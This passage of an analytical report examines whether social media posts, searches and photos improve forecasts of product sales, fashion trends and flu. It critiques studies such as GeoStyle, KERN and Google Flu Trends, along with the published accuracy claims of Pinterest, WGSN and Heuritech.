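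They next used a Granger test, which checks whether past tweets help to explain sales once past sales are in the model. This is close to the incremental-value question, except that the test evaluates the model on the same data used to fit it. They found no effect in either country with four weeks of past data, and an effect in Spain with five weeks or more. But Spain averaged fewer than two positive tweets by people per week, so a couple of enthusiastic customers could have changed the result.

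Dijkman and colleagues cautiously concluded that a company needs about 40 tweets a week for this kind of forecast. They based the figure on the difference in results between the Netherlands, with 41 tweets a week, and Germany, with 35. Four countries and one company are not enough to establish a threshold, and other differences between the countries could explain the results equally well.

Kolchyna and colleagues ran a much larger study, using daily sales and more than 150 million tweets for 75 retail brands between November 2013 and October 2014. The brands sold clothes, shoes, furniture, games and other ordinary goods. They looked for days when the balance of positive and negative tweets about a brand was unusually favourable, and for days when its sales were unusually high. They compared each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, so that a regular Friday promotion would not count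 as a spike. To estimate how often sentiment and sales spikes would coincide by chance, they moved the sales spikes to random dates 1,000 times.

| Time after the Twitter spike | Followed by a sales spike | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days | 161 of 810 (20%) | 137 of 810 (17%) |
| Within 21 days | 434 of 810 (54%) | 418 of 810 (52%) |

A manager who ordered extra stock after every Twitter spike would have seen a sales spike within a week 20% of the time. That precision was only 18% higher than chance in relative terms. For sales spikes within three weeks, the advantage was 4%.

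Kolchyna and colleagues considered both results statistically significant because the counts were outside the 95% confidence interval for the average of 1,000 random runs. But that average varies much less than individual runs do, and the observed counts should be compared with the spread of individual runs. If the 810 Twitter spikes were independent, the standard deviation of individual runs would be about 11 for the seven-day count and 14 for the 21-day count. The seven-day count would then be a little more than two standard deviations above the random average, so the result may be real. The 21-day count would be only about one standard deviation above it, which could easily be luck. The true spread is probably wider because several Twitter spikes can precede the same sales spike.

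The researchers also sorted the Twitter spikes into six groups by shape, and four of the groups predicted sales spikes better than all the spikes combined. A live system could not easily use this finding, because a spike's shape includes how it fades. The spikes lasted 7 to 42 days, so sales might spike before anyone knew which group the Twitter spike belonged to.

Neither study tested whether tweets improved a forecast of new sales based on past sales, prices and promotions. For ordinary products, the case for using tweets is therefore weak, although these studies do not rule out a small benefit.

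### Instagram posts and kitchenware colours

Newer software can look for posts likely to make people want to buy something, instead of counting every mention. The University of Florida's *Social media can reveal which product features consumers want, study finds*, published in August 2026, describes research using more than 3 million Instagram posts and one kitchenware manufacturer's sales. A deep-learning system identified such posts from their text and images, and the researchers then counted how often those posts mentioned a particular feature, such as a colour.

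When these posts mentioned a colour more often, products in that colour sold more. The relationship was stronger online than in physical shops, and stronger for products that customers can judge before buying than for products whose quality matters more in use. These differences make sense if people choose partly from pictures, since a photograph shows a pan's colour better than how well it cooks.

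The University of Florida reports an association between the Instagram measure and sales, but doesn't report testing forecasts against later sales. The researchers call the relationship an effect on sales and suggest that companies use the measure to plan stock. But if the manufacturer launched a sage-green range, sent pans to influencers and gave the range the best place on its website, mentions and sales of sage green would both rise, even if the posts persuaded nobody. To show that the measure improves forecasts, the researchers would need to predict each colour's later sales with and without it, using a baseline that included the colour's past sales and the company's marketing plans.

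### When signals help most

The case for signals is strongest for new products, because persistence and exponential smoothing need past sales. In the Yahoo research, searches alone could forecast films and games before the first sales figures came out. Schaer and colleagues excluded such forecasts from their review but called the research on them promising. Their own test could not cover launches because each model needed at least 20 weeks of sales.

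Forecasters already have some useful information about a new product, such as its price, how many shops will stock it and how similar products sold. That is why public data often beat searches in the Yahoo research. It can also take years to learn whether a signal works for one company's launches. The company in *Investigation of Social Media Metrics With* (2025) launches two new promotional products each year for Father's Day, so it would need five years to collect ten cases.

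The evidence is mixed on whether mentions and searches are more useful at short horizons than at long ones. In Kolchyna and colleagues' study, Twitter spikes beat chance by more within seven days than within 21. When Schaer and colleagues let their video game model use searches from the same week, its error fell from 18.8% to 14.5% above that of persistence. But searches improved their autoregressive model more for forecasts six weeks ahead than one week ahead. Google found that trailer searches were most informative four weeks before a film's release, even though search volume was higher closer to the date. Schaer and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of car sales by Fantazzini and Toktamysova, which found searches particularly helpful at longer horizons.

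The best forecast horizon probably depends on how long people take to decide. Someone may spend months comparing cars before buying one, but order a video game minutes after searching for it. INFORMS's *The Predictive Power of Social Media* reports that social media data helped forecast demand for clothing colours and fits months before the season, so a signal can still be useful at a long horizon.

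Signals are also more reliable for products that many people discuss. If posts were independent, chance would typically move a count of 40 mentions a week by about 16%, but a count of 4,000 by only 1.6%. Films have a large advantage in the number of posts they attract. Even *Transylmania*, the least discussed film in Asur and Huberman's study, had about 460 tweets in the week before its release, ten times as many as the printing company had in its busiest country.

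But a reliable count of searches does not necessarily improve a forecast based on past sales. *Call of Duty* and *FIFA* were among the best-known games in the world, and people surely searched often for the Nintendo Wii too. Searches did not clearly improve on the best forecast made without them in either study.

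## How accurate are forecasts of fashion and taste?

Researchers can forecast how common a garment, colour or style will be in social media photos six months to a year ahead, and their models have beaten simple baselines. But much of the accuracy comes from repeating seasonal patterns, and the models were not tested on sales. Companies that publish fashion forecasts claim accuracy of 80% to 94%, but they reveal too little about their tests for anyone to tell how much of that is skill.

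### Turning photos into time series

Before researchers can forecast a style, they have to measure how common it is. *GeoStyle* (Mall, Matzen and colleagues, 2019) used 7.7 million images of people from Instagram and Flickr, covering 44 cities. An earlier project had labelled the clothes in about 27,000 of the images by hand. The researchers trained a neural network on those labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the other photos showed attributes such as a scarf, a dress or mostly yellow clothes. They averaged these probabilities for each city and week. If a city had four photos in a week, with scarf probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, its value for scarves that week was 0.5. They also grouped photos of people dressed in similar ways, which let them follow whole styles as well as single attributes.

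The share of people wearing an item in photos can change even if people dress the same as before. If 20% of people in a city wear scarves and a week's photos show only 100 people, chance alone will typically shift the measured share by about 4 percentage points. The photos also show only people who appear in public posts, and Mall and colleagues left correcting such biases to later research.

### GeoStyle's six-month forecasts

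Mall and colleagues modelled each series as a mix of a straight line and a repeating cycle:

f(t) = (1 − r) × (a + b × t) + r × m × e^(k × sin(ωt + φ) − k),

where *t* is the week, r sets the balance between the two parts, a and b are the line's starting level and slope, and m is the height of the cycle's peaks. The length and timing of the cycle depend on ω and φ, and k determines how sharp the peaks are. With k close to 0, the cycle is an ordinary wave. With k = 3, it is at only 5% of its peak halfway between the low point and the high point, so the rise is short and steep. Scarves in Bangkok and dresses in Moscow had the sharpest peaks, perhaps because Bangkok has a short winter and Moscow a short summer.

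The model forecast each of the next 26 weeks. The table shows average percentage errors.

| Forecast | Single attributes | Whole styles |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 21.0% | 44.6% |
| Exponential smoothing | 20.6% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary yearly wave | 16.1% | 23.2% |
| GeoStyle | 15.7% | 21.8% |

For single attributes, GeoStyle's error was 25% lower than that of persistence but only 2% lower than that of an ordinary wave, or 11% lower than the wave's when measured in percentage points of popularity. Mall and colleagues claimed an improvement of more than 20% over earlier work, meaning exponential smoothing, the best method in the 2017 study *Fashion Forward*. But neither exponential smoothing nor persistence accounts for the seasons, so in February both would predict that many people will wear scarves in August. The comparison also omits repeating the value from the same week a year earlier,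 which is probably the rule a shop would try first.

GeoStyle's advantage disappeared in a city that was not in the neural network's training data. Mall and colleagues fitted the model to photos from Barcelona up to mid-2017 and forecast the following year. The model's average error was 4.3 percentage points, the same as for an ordinary wave plus a straight line, compared with 4.7 for an autoregressive model. Mall and colleagues suspected that Barcelona's mild weather made an ordinary wave good enough.

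Clothing retailers already know that people wear scarves in winter. They would learn more from the model's long-term trends, such as more people wearing black each year. Mall and colleagues did not report separately how well the model forecast these slower changes.

The researchers also used the model to detect weeks when an attribute was much more common than expected. Yellow clothes surged in Bangkok in early December, when Thais celebrated the king's birthday. They found explanations for all of the most prominent surges, but for only 60% of the total.

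### KERN's forecasts for smaller groups

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Fashion Trend Forecasting*, argued that GeoStyle covered too few items, most of them with simple seasonal patterns. They collected about 680,000 Instagram images from July 2014 to June 2019 and used a commercial tool to tag 197 garments, attributes and styles. Other software estimated each user's age and gender. They then measured how common each item was every half month among groups such as women aged 18 to 25 in London, which produced about 8,000 time series.

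Their model, KERN, is a neural network that processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward. Ma and colleagues trained one network on all the series together, whereas GeoStyle fits each series separately. They also added fashion knowledge in two ways. They trained KERN to give similar representations to series with similar histories, and they supplied a hierarchy of clothing terms so that information about peplums, for example, could inform the forecast for dresses.

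The table compares KERN's average percentage errors with those of simpler methods. The second column uses the GeoStyle data, and the last two use Ma and colleagues' own data.

| Forecast | GeoStyle data, next half year | New data, next half year | New data, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 21.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Straight line | 24.4% | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| GeoStyle's model | 16.0% | 52.4% | 53.1% |
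| KERN | 14.2% | 30.0% | 33.5% |

On the new data, KERN was the most accurate model, with errors 27% to 31% below those of the best alternative. GeoStyle's model had easily beaten persistence on its own data, but here it did worse than persistence over half a year. The new series are much noisier. If spread evenly, the 680,000 images would give only about 77 per group every half month, and a model fitted to one short, noisy series can easily fit a cycle to random variation. KERN could reduce that risk by learning from thousands of series at once.

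The fashion knowledge contributed very little. When Ma and colleagues removed both kinds, the average absolute error rose by 0.5% for half-year forecasts and 2.9% for one-year forecasts, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared network.

The test may also overstate KERN's accuracy. Researchers normally choose a model's settings using validation data from one period, then test the model on a later one. Ma and colleagues instead used alternate points from the same forecast window, for example early January for validation and late January for the test. Settings that suited the validation points would probably suit the neighbouring test points too. The direct effect is probably modest compared with a 30% improvement, but a test on a later year would show whether it is. Like Mall and colleagues, Ma and colleagues did not compare their model with a forecast that repeats last year's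 value.

### Searches for Burberry

More complex models do not always forecast fashion better. *Googling Fashion* (2019) forecast Google searches for the British luxury brand Burberry from past searches for the brand. None of the four standard methods it tested was best at every forecast horizon, and a neural network was the worst. But the same kind of network, when given data with the noise removed, beat all four at every horizon. Most of the differences were statistically significant.

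The result covers one well-established brand with strongly seasonal searches, so it is weak evidence about new brands or styles. It also covers only searches, and the researchers left open whether searches could predict a fashion brand's sales. As an example of why the two may differ, they noted that searches for Dolce & Gabbana peaked in November 2018, during the outcry over an advertising campaign that showed a Chinese woman struggling to eat pizza with chopsticks.

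### How Pinterest chooses its trends

Pinterest, a site where people save pictures of clothes, rooms and recipes, publishes one of the best-known commercial forecasts, an annual list of trends for the coming year called Pinterest Predicts. Gordon and Stanback (2022), in *Pinterest Predicts*, described how the company made the list for 2023. After adjusting for seasonal patterns, it found about 500,000 search terms with enough volume and growth over two years. A statistical score helped identify those likely to keep growing, and staff inspected the search-volume curves to find trends close to their start. Teams of writers, designers and researchers then grouped the terms into about 50 trends and cut these to about 30, and the published list had 27.

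The latest lists also use software that looks for patterns in the pictures, but people still choose the final trends. Each trend is a group of related searches under a catchy name. "Cool Blue", from the list for 2026, includes "icy blue", "glacier aesthetic" and "ice blue wedding dress".

These searches were already rising when Pinterest chose them. The 2026 list drew on searches from September 2023 to August 2025, according to PPC Land's *pinterest unveils 21 consumer trends for 2026 advertising campaigns*. Pinterest (2025) reported that searches had grown 50% for "icy blue", 90% for "baggy suit" and 225% for "80s luxury". Pinterest calls the list "not-yet-trending", which may be true of the wider world, but on Pinterest it had already detected the rises and was forecasting that they would continue.

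### What does 88% mean?

Pinterest says that 88% of its predicted trends came true over six years, but its definition of success is loose. On its page about the 2025 list, Pinterest defined success as "sustained growth well into the following year", without a minimum amount of growth or a fixed end date. The source note for the 88% lists three measures, all from Pinterest's own data: searches, saves, and clicks from product pictures to shops. It does not specify whether a trend must grow on all three.

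That detail could change the score a great deal. Suppose a trend has a 50% chance of growing on each measure, and the three are independent. The chance that it grows on all three is 12.5%, but the chance that it grows on at least one is 87.5%. The closeness of that figure to 88% is a coincidence. Real searches, saves and clicks tend to move together, so the actual gap would probably be smaller.

The figure has also risen in a way that Pinterest's announcements do not explain. The company gave itself 80% for each of the first three years, and Communicate's *PINTEREST PREDICTS 2025* still reported "nearly 80%" over five. Even a perfect sixth year would raise a five-year average of 80% only to (5 × 80 + 100) / 6 = 83%. If Pinterest counts every trend equally instead of averaging the years, the sixth year matters even less, because the 2025 list had only 20 trends. The 2020 list had 100, and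 the 2022 list had more than 175, according to Campaign Canada's *Pinterest Predicts... Bejewelled Eyes, Goth Baby Clothes And More For 2022*. Pinterest has probably regraded some older forecasts or changed its scoring.

Pinterest's growth could make a flat trend look like a success, as Reddit's growth did for memes. Pinterest had over 400 million monthly users in December 2022 (Pinterest, 2022) and 600 million by the time of the 2026 list. It adjusts search counts when it chooses trends and may also do so when it grades them, but the source note for the 88% figure doesn't mention an adjustment.

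An outsider could answer most of these questions with a list of every trend, its search terms and its result. Gordon and Stanback promised an annual scorecard that would also explain why some predictions failed. Two earlier reviews named only successes. Pinterest's *we called the trends*, which covers 2020, gives a score of 80% on 100 trends, which implies 20 failures, but names none of them. In *We called it*, Habig (2021) graded the 2021 list in September, with more than three months of the year left.

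Habig's best-documented example is a poor test of forecasting because the reported growth happened before the forecast came out. Searches for jalapeño pepper jelly recipes took off in March 2020 and grew 30-fold over the next six months. Pinterest included them in its trends for 2021, which it planned to publish in December 2020.

### How many other rising topics keep rising?

The most important missing number is the share of qualifying topics not picked by Pinterest that also kept growing. Suppose Pinterest picks 25 trends and 22 of them (88%) keep growing. The table shows how random picks from the same pool of rising topics would do.

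| Share of all rising topics that keep growing | Expected successes from 25 random picks | Pinterest's 22 successes compared with random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 2.2 times as many |
| 70% | 17.5 | 1.3 times as many |
| 88% | 22 | The same |

The selection process is very good in the first case, but in the last, random selection would score as well as Pinterest's teams of researchers.

Pinterest's other marketing suggests that the share of rising topics that keep rising is not low. Habig cited a study by Black Swan Data, a company that predicts consumer trends, which found that trends on Pinterest kept growing for over 20% longer than trends elsewhere. Pinterest now says they grow for nearly twice as long. If rising topics on Pinterest usually keep rising, an 88% success rate is weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

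The same question applies to Black Swan's *The Anatomy of a Pinterest Trend*, which describes a score that predicts with 89% accuracy whether a consumer trend will last or fade.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Pinterest sells advertisers the right to sponsor its predicted trends, and tells them in its guide that "trends belong to the brands that get there first". A sponsor gets "exclusive rights to a designated trend" and help producing a campaign, and can pay to extend the rights for a year.

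Pinterest uses "Eclectic Grandpa", a 2024 trend for retro knitwear and similar clothes, to show how well its forecasts work. By June 2024, web mentions had risen 127% in a year, and clicks on products for "gingham pants" had risen 2,825%. But Walmart was the trend's exclusive sponsor and ran videos, shopping ads and influencer posts. Some of the growth may have come from that campaign, and Pinterest does not separate the campaign's effect from other growth.

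Other brands have also used Pinterest's predicted trends in their advertising. The furniture retailer Wayfair built a campaign around the 2024 trend "Jazz Revival". When Pinterest released its 2025 list, it and the hotel company Marriott were already offering a free mountain trip to promote "Peak Travel", according to MediaPost's *Castlecore, Fisherman Aesthetic, Primary Colors*. Sponsors have a reason to choose trends that look likely to succeed anyway, so comparing sponsored and unsponsored trends could not show how much the advertising helped.

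Forecasts can influence fashion without any sponsorship. Wallpaper's *Is AI the future of fashion trend forecasting?* describes how Prada, Louis Vuitton and New Balance use data from Heuritech, a French forecasting company, to shape upcoming products, which high-street shops then adapt for the mass market. If enough brands follow the same forecast that suede will be popular, shops will stock more suede and people will post more pictures of it.

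A forecaster could measure how much publicity helps its predictions come true by publishing a random half of them and keeping the rest secret. If 80% of the published trends grew, compared with 65% of the secret ones and 50% of all rising topics, publicity would account for 15 percentage points and good selection for another 15. Pinterest probably won't run this test, because it would have to give up half of its sponsorships.

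A self-fulfilling forecast can still be useful to a shop, since customers may want the item whatever the reason. But if too many shops act on the same advice, they could together stock more suede jackets than there are buyers and have to discount them, even if the forecast was right about demand.

### Fortune's check of the 2026 list

*Pinterest says its trend forecasts are 88% accurate* (Glodek, 2026), an article for Fortune, assessed how two of the 21 trends on the 2026 list had turned out by October.

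The first was "Brooched", the prediction that millennial and baby-boomer men would start wearing heirloom brooches. On Pinterest, searches for "brooch outfit ideas" had risen since June and reached 92 on a scale of 100 in early October. Designers including Giorgio Armani, Ralph Lauren and Tory Burch had shown brooches on the runway. This is reasonable evidence that brooches became more fashionable, but it doesn't show that men were wearing them. Google searches for "brooch" had peaked in February, so interest outside Pinterest may not have kept growing through the year.

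The evidence for the second trend, circus-inspired decoration called "Funhaus", was a photo of the actor Richard E. Grant's dining room, with circus masks and bunting. Pinterest had reported a 130% rise in searches for "circus interior" before the forecast. Glodek gave no figure for searches afterwards, so the article doesn't show whether the growth continued.

Even if both predictions were right, they are only two of 21, and nothing indicates that Glodek picked them at random, so the overall accuracy could be almost anything. Pinterest released its 2023 list on 7 December 2022 and its 2026 list on 9 December 2025, so it will probably release its 2027 list, possibly with a new score, in early December 2026.

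### WGSN's 94% and Heuritech's 90%

WGSN is a large forecasting company that sells reports to fashion brands and retailers. Its page *Our commitment is to deliver trusted, accurate and actionable trend forecasting* claims 94% accuracy for the company's TrendCurve forecasts. These combine social media posts, searches, surveys, catwalk images and data on more than 300 million products that WGSN tracks in online shops, and analysts check the results. The page does not specify how WGSN measures accuracy, how far ahead it forecasts or what baseline it uses.

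Forecasters often calculate accuracy by subtracting the average percentage error from 100%. By that measure, a forecast can be 94% accurate and still miss all of a trend's growth. Suppose green dresses make up 10% of all dresses this year and 10.6% next year. A persistence forecast of 10% misses by 0.6 / 10.6 = 5.7%, so it is 94% accurate. The same conversion makes GeoStyle's model 84% accurate and persistence 79% accurate on the same data. WGSN may be forecasting much steadier series than GeoStyle's, or its 94% may be how often it correctly predicts a rise or fall.

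Heuritech's *Fashion forecasting* claims accuracy of more than 90% up to two years ahead, but it too gives no error measure or baseline. Heuritech uses software to find shapes, fabrics, prints and colours in millions of social media images, the same general approach as GeoStyle and KERN. Two years is twice KERN's longest horizon, at which KERN's average error was 33.5%. Heuritech has far more images, which would reduce the noise considerably but wouldn't make it possible to predict what a celebrity will wear in 18 months.

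Heuritech does give some specific forecasts. For example, it says it forecast 67% growth in animal print among women in the European Union for early 2025, and that animal print became one of the year's main sources of growth. It doesn't give the actual growth. If growth were actually 20%, the forecast would be right about the direction, but a shop that raised its order by 67% would have 39% more stock than it needed.

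Heuritech forecast that in 2026 crocodile prints would grow 54% in the autumn and winter season, animal prints overall would fall 16%, and large dots would grow 147% in the last quarter. These forecasts are much easier to test than a claim of 90% accuracy, because they include a number and a date. To check them, outsiders would need Heuritech's image counts and exact definitions, such as how big a dot must be to count as large.

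Heuritech's evidence of business value is one brand that used its forecasts and whose sell-through, the share of stock that customers buy, rose 5% in a single season. The 5% could be a relative increase (from 60% to 63%, for example) or an increase in percentage points (from 60% to 65%). Heuritech doesn't compare the brand with similar ones that did not use its forecasts, so the improvement could have come from better weather or lower prices.

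### Agreement between WGSN and EDITED

In *Traditional Versus Big-Data Based Fashion Trend Forecasting*, DuBreuil and Lu (2019) compared WGSN's forecasts with those of EDITED, a company that analyses retail data. They treated WGSN as an example of traditional forecasting by human experts. WGSN now uses AI as well, so the contrast is less clear.

*Traditional vs. big-data fashion trend forecasting* (2020) compares 20 pairs of forecasts by two companies for women's clothes in American shops in spring and summer 2018. The companies agreed most closely on patterns, such as stripes or florals, fairly closely on colours, and least on design details.

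DuBreuil and Lu compared two companies' forecasts without checking either against what people bought or wore, so the comparison can't support their conclusion that data tools are good at forecasting colour and pattern. Two forecasters who both predict navy blue every season will agree perfectly, whether or not navy sells. The companies may also agree because both can see the same catwalk shows. With only 20 pairs, a statistical test can easily miss real differences, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the forecasts are alike.

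If a data tool produces much the same list of colours as a panel of experts, a brand may not need to pay for both.

### Why buyers may still want a shortlist

A retailer's buyers have to choose products long before customers see them, so they can't wait until they are certain what will sell. Traditional forecasts come out 18 to 24 months before the selling season, according to EDITED, which sells an alternative based on retail data. Buyers can't investigate 500,000 rising searches, but they can start with a list of 30 and check each idea against their own sales or order a small quantity first.

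A shortlist used in this way can be valuable even if it is much less than 90% accurate. Suppose a retailer tests 20 new styles, and each success earns $50,000 while each failure loses $10,000. If its buyers normally pick successful styles 30% of the time, the retailer can expect 6 successes and a profit of $160,000. If the forecaster's shortlist raises the success rate to 40%, it can expect 8 successes and a profit of $280,000, so the shortlist is worth up to $120,000.

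A shortlist of forecast styles is useful to a retailer only if it beats the buyers' own choices. To test this, the retailer could write down both lists before the season, order similar quantities from each, and count how many styles on each list sell out at full price within eight weeks. With only 20 styles on each list, luck can easily hide the difference between a sell-out rate of 30% and one of 40%. The retailer would need about 180 styles on each list for that difference to be twice its standard error, which would take nine seasons at 20 styles a season.

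## Why do forecasts that pass tests fail in use?

A test shows how a forecasting method would have done on past data. The method can still fail later if people start searching or posting for different reasons, if a platform changes its counts or rankings, or if someone fakes the activity. Other methods pass only because they were tested with information that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

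### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to report the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, so Google tried to estimate the current share from searches.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, counted 50 million common American queries week by week from 2003. They tested each query separately to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures in nine regions, ranked the queries, and added up the best ones. The fit was best with 45 queries, on subjects such as flu complications and cold remedies. It dropped sharply after the 81st, "oscar nominations", which had probably ranked so high because awards season falls in winter. The final formula was

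logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q),

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to past data.

They then tested the formula properly, on 42 weeks of data they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But the test covered little more than one flu season, and correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together. Estimates exactly twice as high as the true figures would have a correlation of 1. They also did not compare the formula with a persistence forecast.

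Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried but healthy people might search for the same things as sick people. The formula counted both groups' searches the same way. Suppose β₁ is 1 and flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits. If a news scare doubles the share of flu searches, the estimate rises to about 3.9% even if nobody else falls ill.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model that year. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the revised model consistently overestimated flu between 2011 and 2013. It estimated about twice as many doctor visits as the CDC recorded at one point in the 2012–13 season. The paper also notes that Google kept changing its search engine, which could affect what people searched for.

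*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) later measured the errors season by season. It compared the CDC's final figures with Google's estimates and with the CDC's first figures, which are incomplete because some clinics report late. The table converts the results to typical errors in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Season | Google Flu Trends | CDC's first figure |
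|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 2010–11 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 2011–12 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 2012–13 | 2.42 | 0.42 |
| 2013–14 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 2014–15 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The 2012–13 season was exceptional, but Google's estimates had larger errors than the CDC's first figures in every season. Google's estimates came out about a week earlier, though, so a fairer baseline is persistence, which repeats the most recent CDC figure. Katsikopoulos and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, using all weeks from March 2007 to August 2015. Google's estimates were off by 0.38 percentage points on average, and persistence was off by 0.20.

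Google revised the model again in 2013, partly to reduce the effect of news coverage. The 2014 version "takes official CDC flu data into account", according to a Google post quoted by The Living Library. Kandula and Shaman found that this last version was not much better than earlier ones. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason.

### Searches combined with official figures

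Kandula and Shaman thought critics had been too harsh, because Google had proposed the service as a supplement to official data. They corrected each Google estimate with a model that also used the previous three weeks of CDC figures and Google estimates. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Cutting squared error by 80% lowers the typical error by about 55%, so the error in 2012–13 would still have been about 1.1 percentage points.

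They then forecast flu one to four weeks ahead, with and without the corrected Google estimates. Adding the estimates reduced the squared error at every horizon, in every season and in all but two regions. But the version with Google data also used the extra correction model, so the searches may not account for all of the improvement.

A method called ARGO combined past flu figures with individual search terms instead of Google's finished estimates. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) reports that ARGO was twice as accurate as combining past flu figures with Google Flu Trends. Searches therefore seem to have contained useful information about flu, even though Google's formula did worse than persistence.

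In a more recent example, the meaning of searches for "loss of smell" changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) reviews earlier studies of these searches. Some found that the searches rose one to three weeks before reported cases. Others found that they rose at the same time or later, especially after news reports had made the symptom well known. The searches may come from infected people who haven't been tested yet or from healthy people who have read about rising cases.

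Velichko and Mahmoud compared forecasts made one to 14 days ahead, with and without search data. Adding searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error in forecasts of reported cases by about 10% on average. Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests less accurate on average, though a forecaster might have expected them to help as much.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *Anchoring Trends* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models of video popularity deteriorate quickly because they learn the appeal of particular songs, memes and editing styles that soon go out of fashion. It proposes sorting videos into groups and giving the model each group's average popularity, along with descriptions written by language models, reasoning that broad groups change less than individual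 fads.

Lee and colleagues tested this method on about 6,000 TikTok videos. The group information lowered the average percentage error from 27.2% to 22.5%, and the descriptions lowered it to 22.3%. But they divided the videos by user, not by date, so the model could train on newer videos than the ones it was tested on. The test therefore shows how well the method works for unfamiliar users, not how well it resists drift. They also do not say whether they left the test videos out of the group averages. The 300 groups have only about 20 videos each on average, so a video's own popularity could noticeably affect its group's average.

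Researchers could test for drift directly by training one model on videos from January and measuring its error each month for the rest of the year without retraining it. They would retrain a second model on new data every month. If only the January model became less accurate, the likely cause would be drift. If both did, the later videos might be harder to predict.

### When the search data change

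The signal can change even if people's behaviour doesn't. Rafe and colleagues downloaded the same 20 Google Trends series in April and August 2026. Only 59.6% of the monthly values for 2014 to 2023 were identical in both downloads, and the average difference was 0.69 points on the 100-point scale. That is almost a quarter of the average error of a one-month persistence forecast on the same series.

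*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) explains why forecasts based on Google Trends can fail in use. Google calculates the values from a random sample of searches, keeps the result for up to a day, and then draws a new sample. The values differ most between samples for rare terms and small places. Google also changes its methods. A change in January 2022 produced higher values, which a model could mistake for a rise in interest.

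Data quality also fell suddenly in early 2024. Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded the same 161 flu-related terms for 52 American locations. On 11 February, 64% of the values were zero. That share rose to 84% two weeks later and 87% by late April. A model trained on the January data would have lost much of its input by March.

The first of their three repair steps deals with zeros. They drop terms that are almost always zero, keep those that rarely are, and group the rest by how similarly they rise and fall. They ask Google for the combined searches of each group, which are more likely to exceed Google's minimum. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks. The combined request had zeros in 40% of weeks, compared with 60% for the sum of the three separate downloads, in which Google had already replaced small values with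 zeros.

The second step smooths out random variation. For each noisy series, they find the curve f that minimises

Σ (x_t − f_t)² + λ × ∫ (f″)² dt,

where x_t is the downloaded value for week *t*. The first part is small when the curve is close to the data, and the second is small when the curve bends little. A larger λ gives a smoother curve but can flatten real peaks. The third step removes long-term rises and falls, so that growth in Google use, for example, doesn't look like growth in flu.

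Djorno and colleagues tested the method on weekly flu admissions to American hospitals from October 2022 to April 2024. The table gives the squared error relative to the same model without search data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Search data | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

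The full method cut the squared error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states, which means the typical error fell by about 35% and 13%. Forecasts that used the raw search data were worse than forecasts that used no search data. However, the raw and cleaned versions used different cutoffs for choosing search terms, so cleaning may not explain the whole gap.

The national result is less certain than its size suggests, because it comes from 80 weeks of data and two significance tests gave conflicting results (p = 0.37 and p = 0.044). The state evidence is stronger, since forecasts improved in 88% of states. The researchers describe the forecasts as one week ahead, but the model's equation uses searches from the same week as the admissions it predicts, which makes them closer to nowcasts.

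In the journal version, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2026) extended the test to three weeks ahead and to several kinds of model. Cleaned search data again improved the forecasts, and raw data often made the statistical models worse. Nobody seems to have tested the method on product sales, where choosing the search terms may be harder than for flu.

### Tests that include the future

A test leaks when it gives the model information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Smoothing the data can easily cause a leak by accident. Suppose weekly searches for a toy are 10, 10, 10 and then 40. Averaging each week with the weeks before and after it gives 20 for the third week, so the rise appears a week before it happened. A model given the smoothed series will seem to predict the jump.

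Djorno and colleagues found that several earlier studies had smoothed the entire series before forecasting. One was *Googling Fashion*, so some of its neural network's advantage in forecasting searches for Burberry may have come from later data that a real forecaster would not have had.

The best protection is to test from successive past dates. For monthly shoe sales, an analyst would:

1. Choose a past date, such as 31 March 2024, and discard everything published after it.
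2. Build the model from what remains and record its forecast for April.
3. Move to 30 April, add the data published since, and forecast May.
4. Repeat this for several years and score all the forecasts together, along with those of a simple baseline.

The publication date matters more than the date the figures describe. If the shoe company publishes its March sales in May, the forecast made on 31 March can't use them. The analyst also needs the figures as first published, because later revisions contain information that arrived afterwards. For flu, the ARGO researchers trained each week's model on the CDC figures available that week, then scored its estimates against the final figures.

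Testing a forecasting method on the data forecasters had at the time is difficult with Google Trends, because its website shows only the current version of past data, which later peaks may have rescaled. A researcher who downloads the 2020 data today cannot see exactly what a forecaster would have seen in 2020.

Even a test without leaks can make a method look more accurate than it is, for example if it includes only topics that became famous, or if researchers try many settings and report the best one.

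### A matched test of one extra signal

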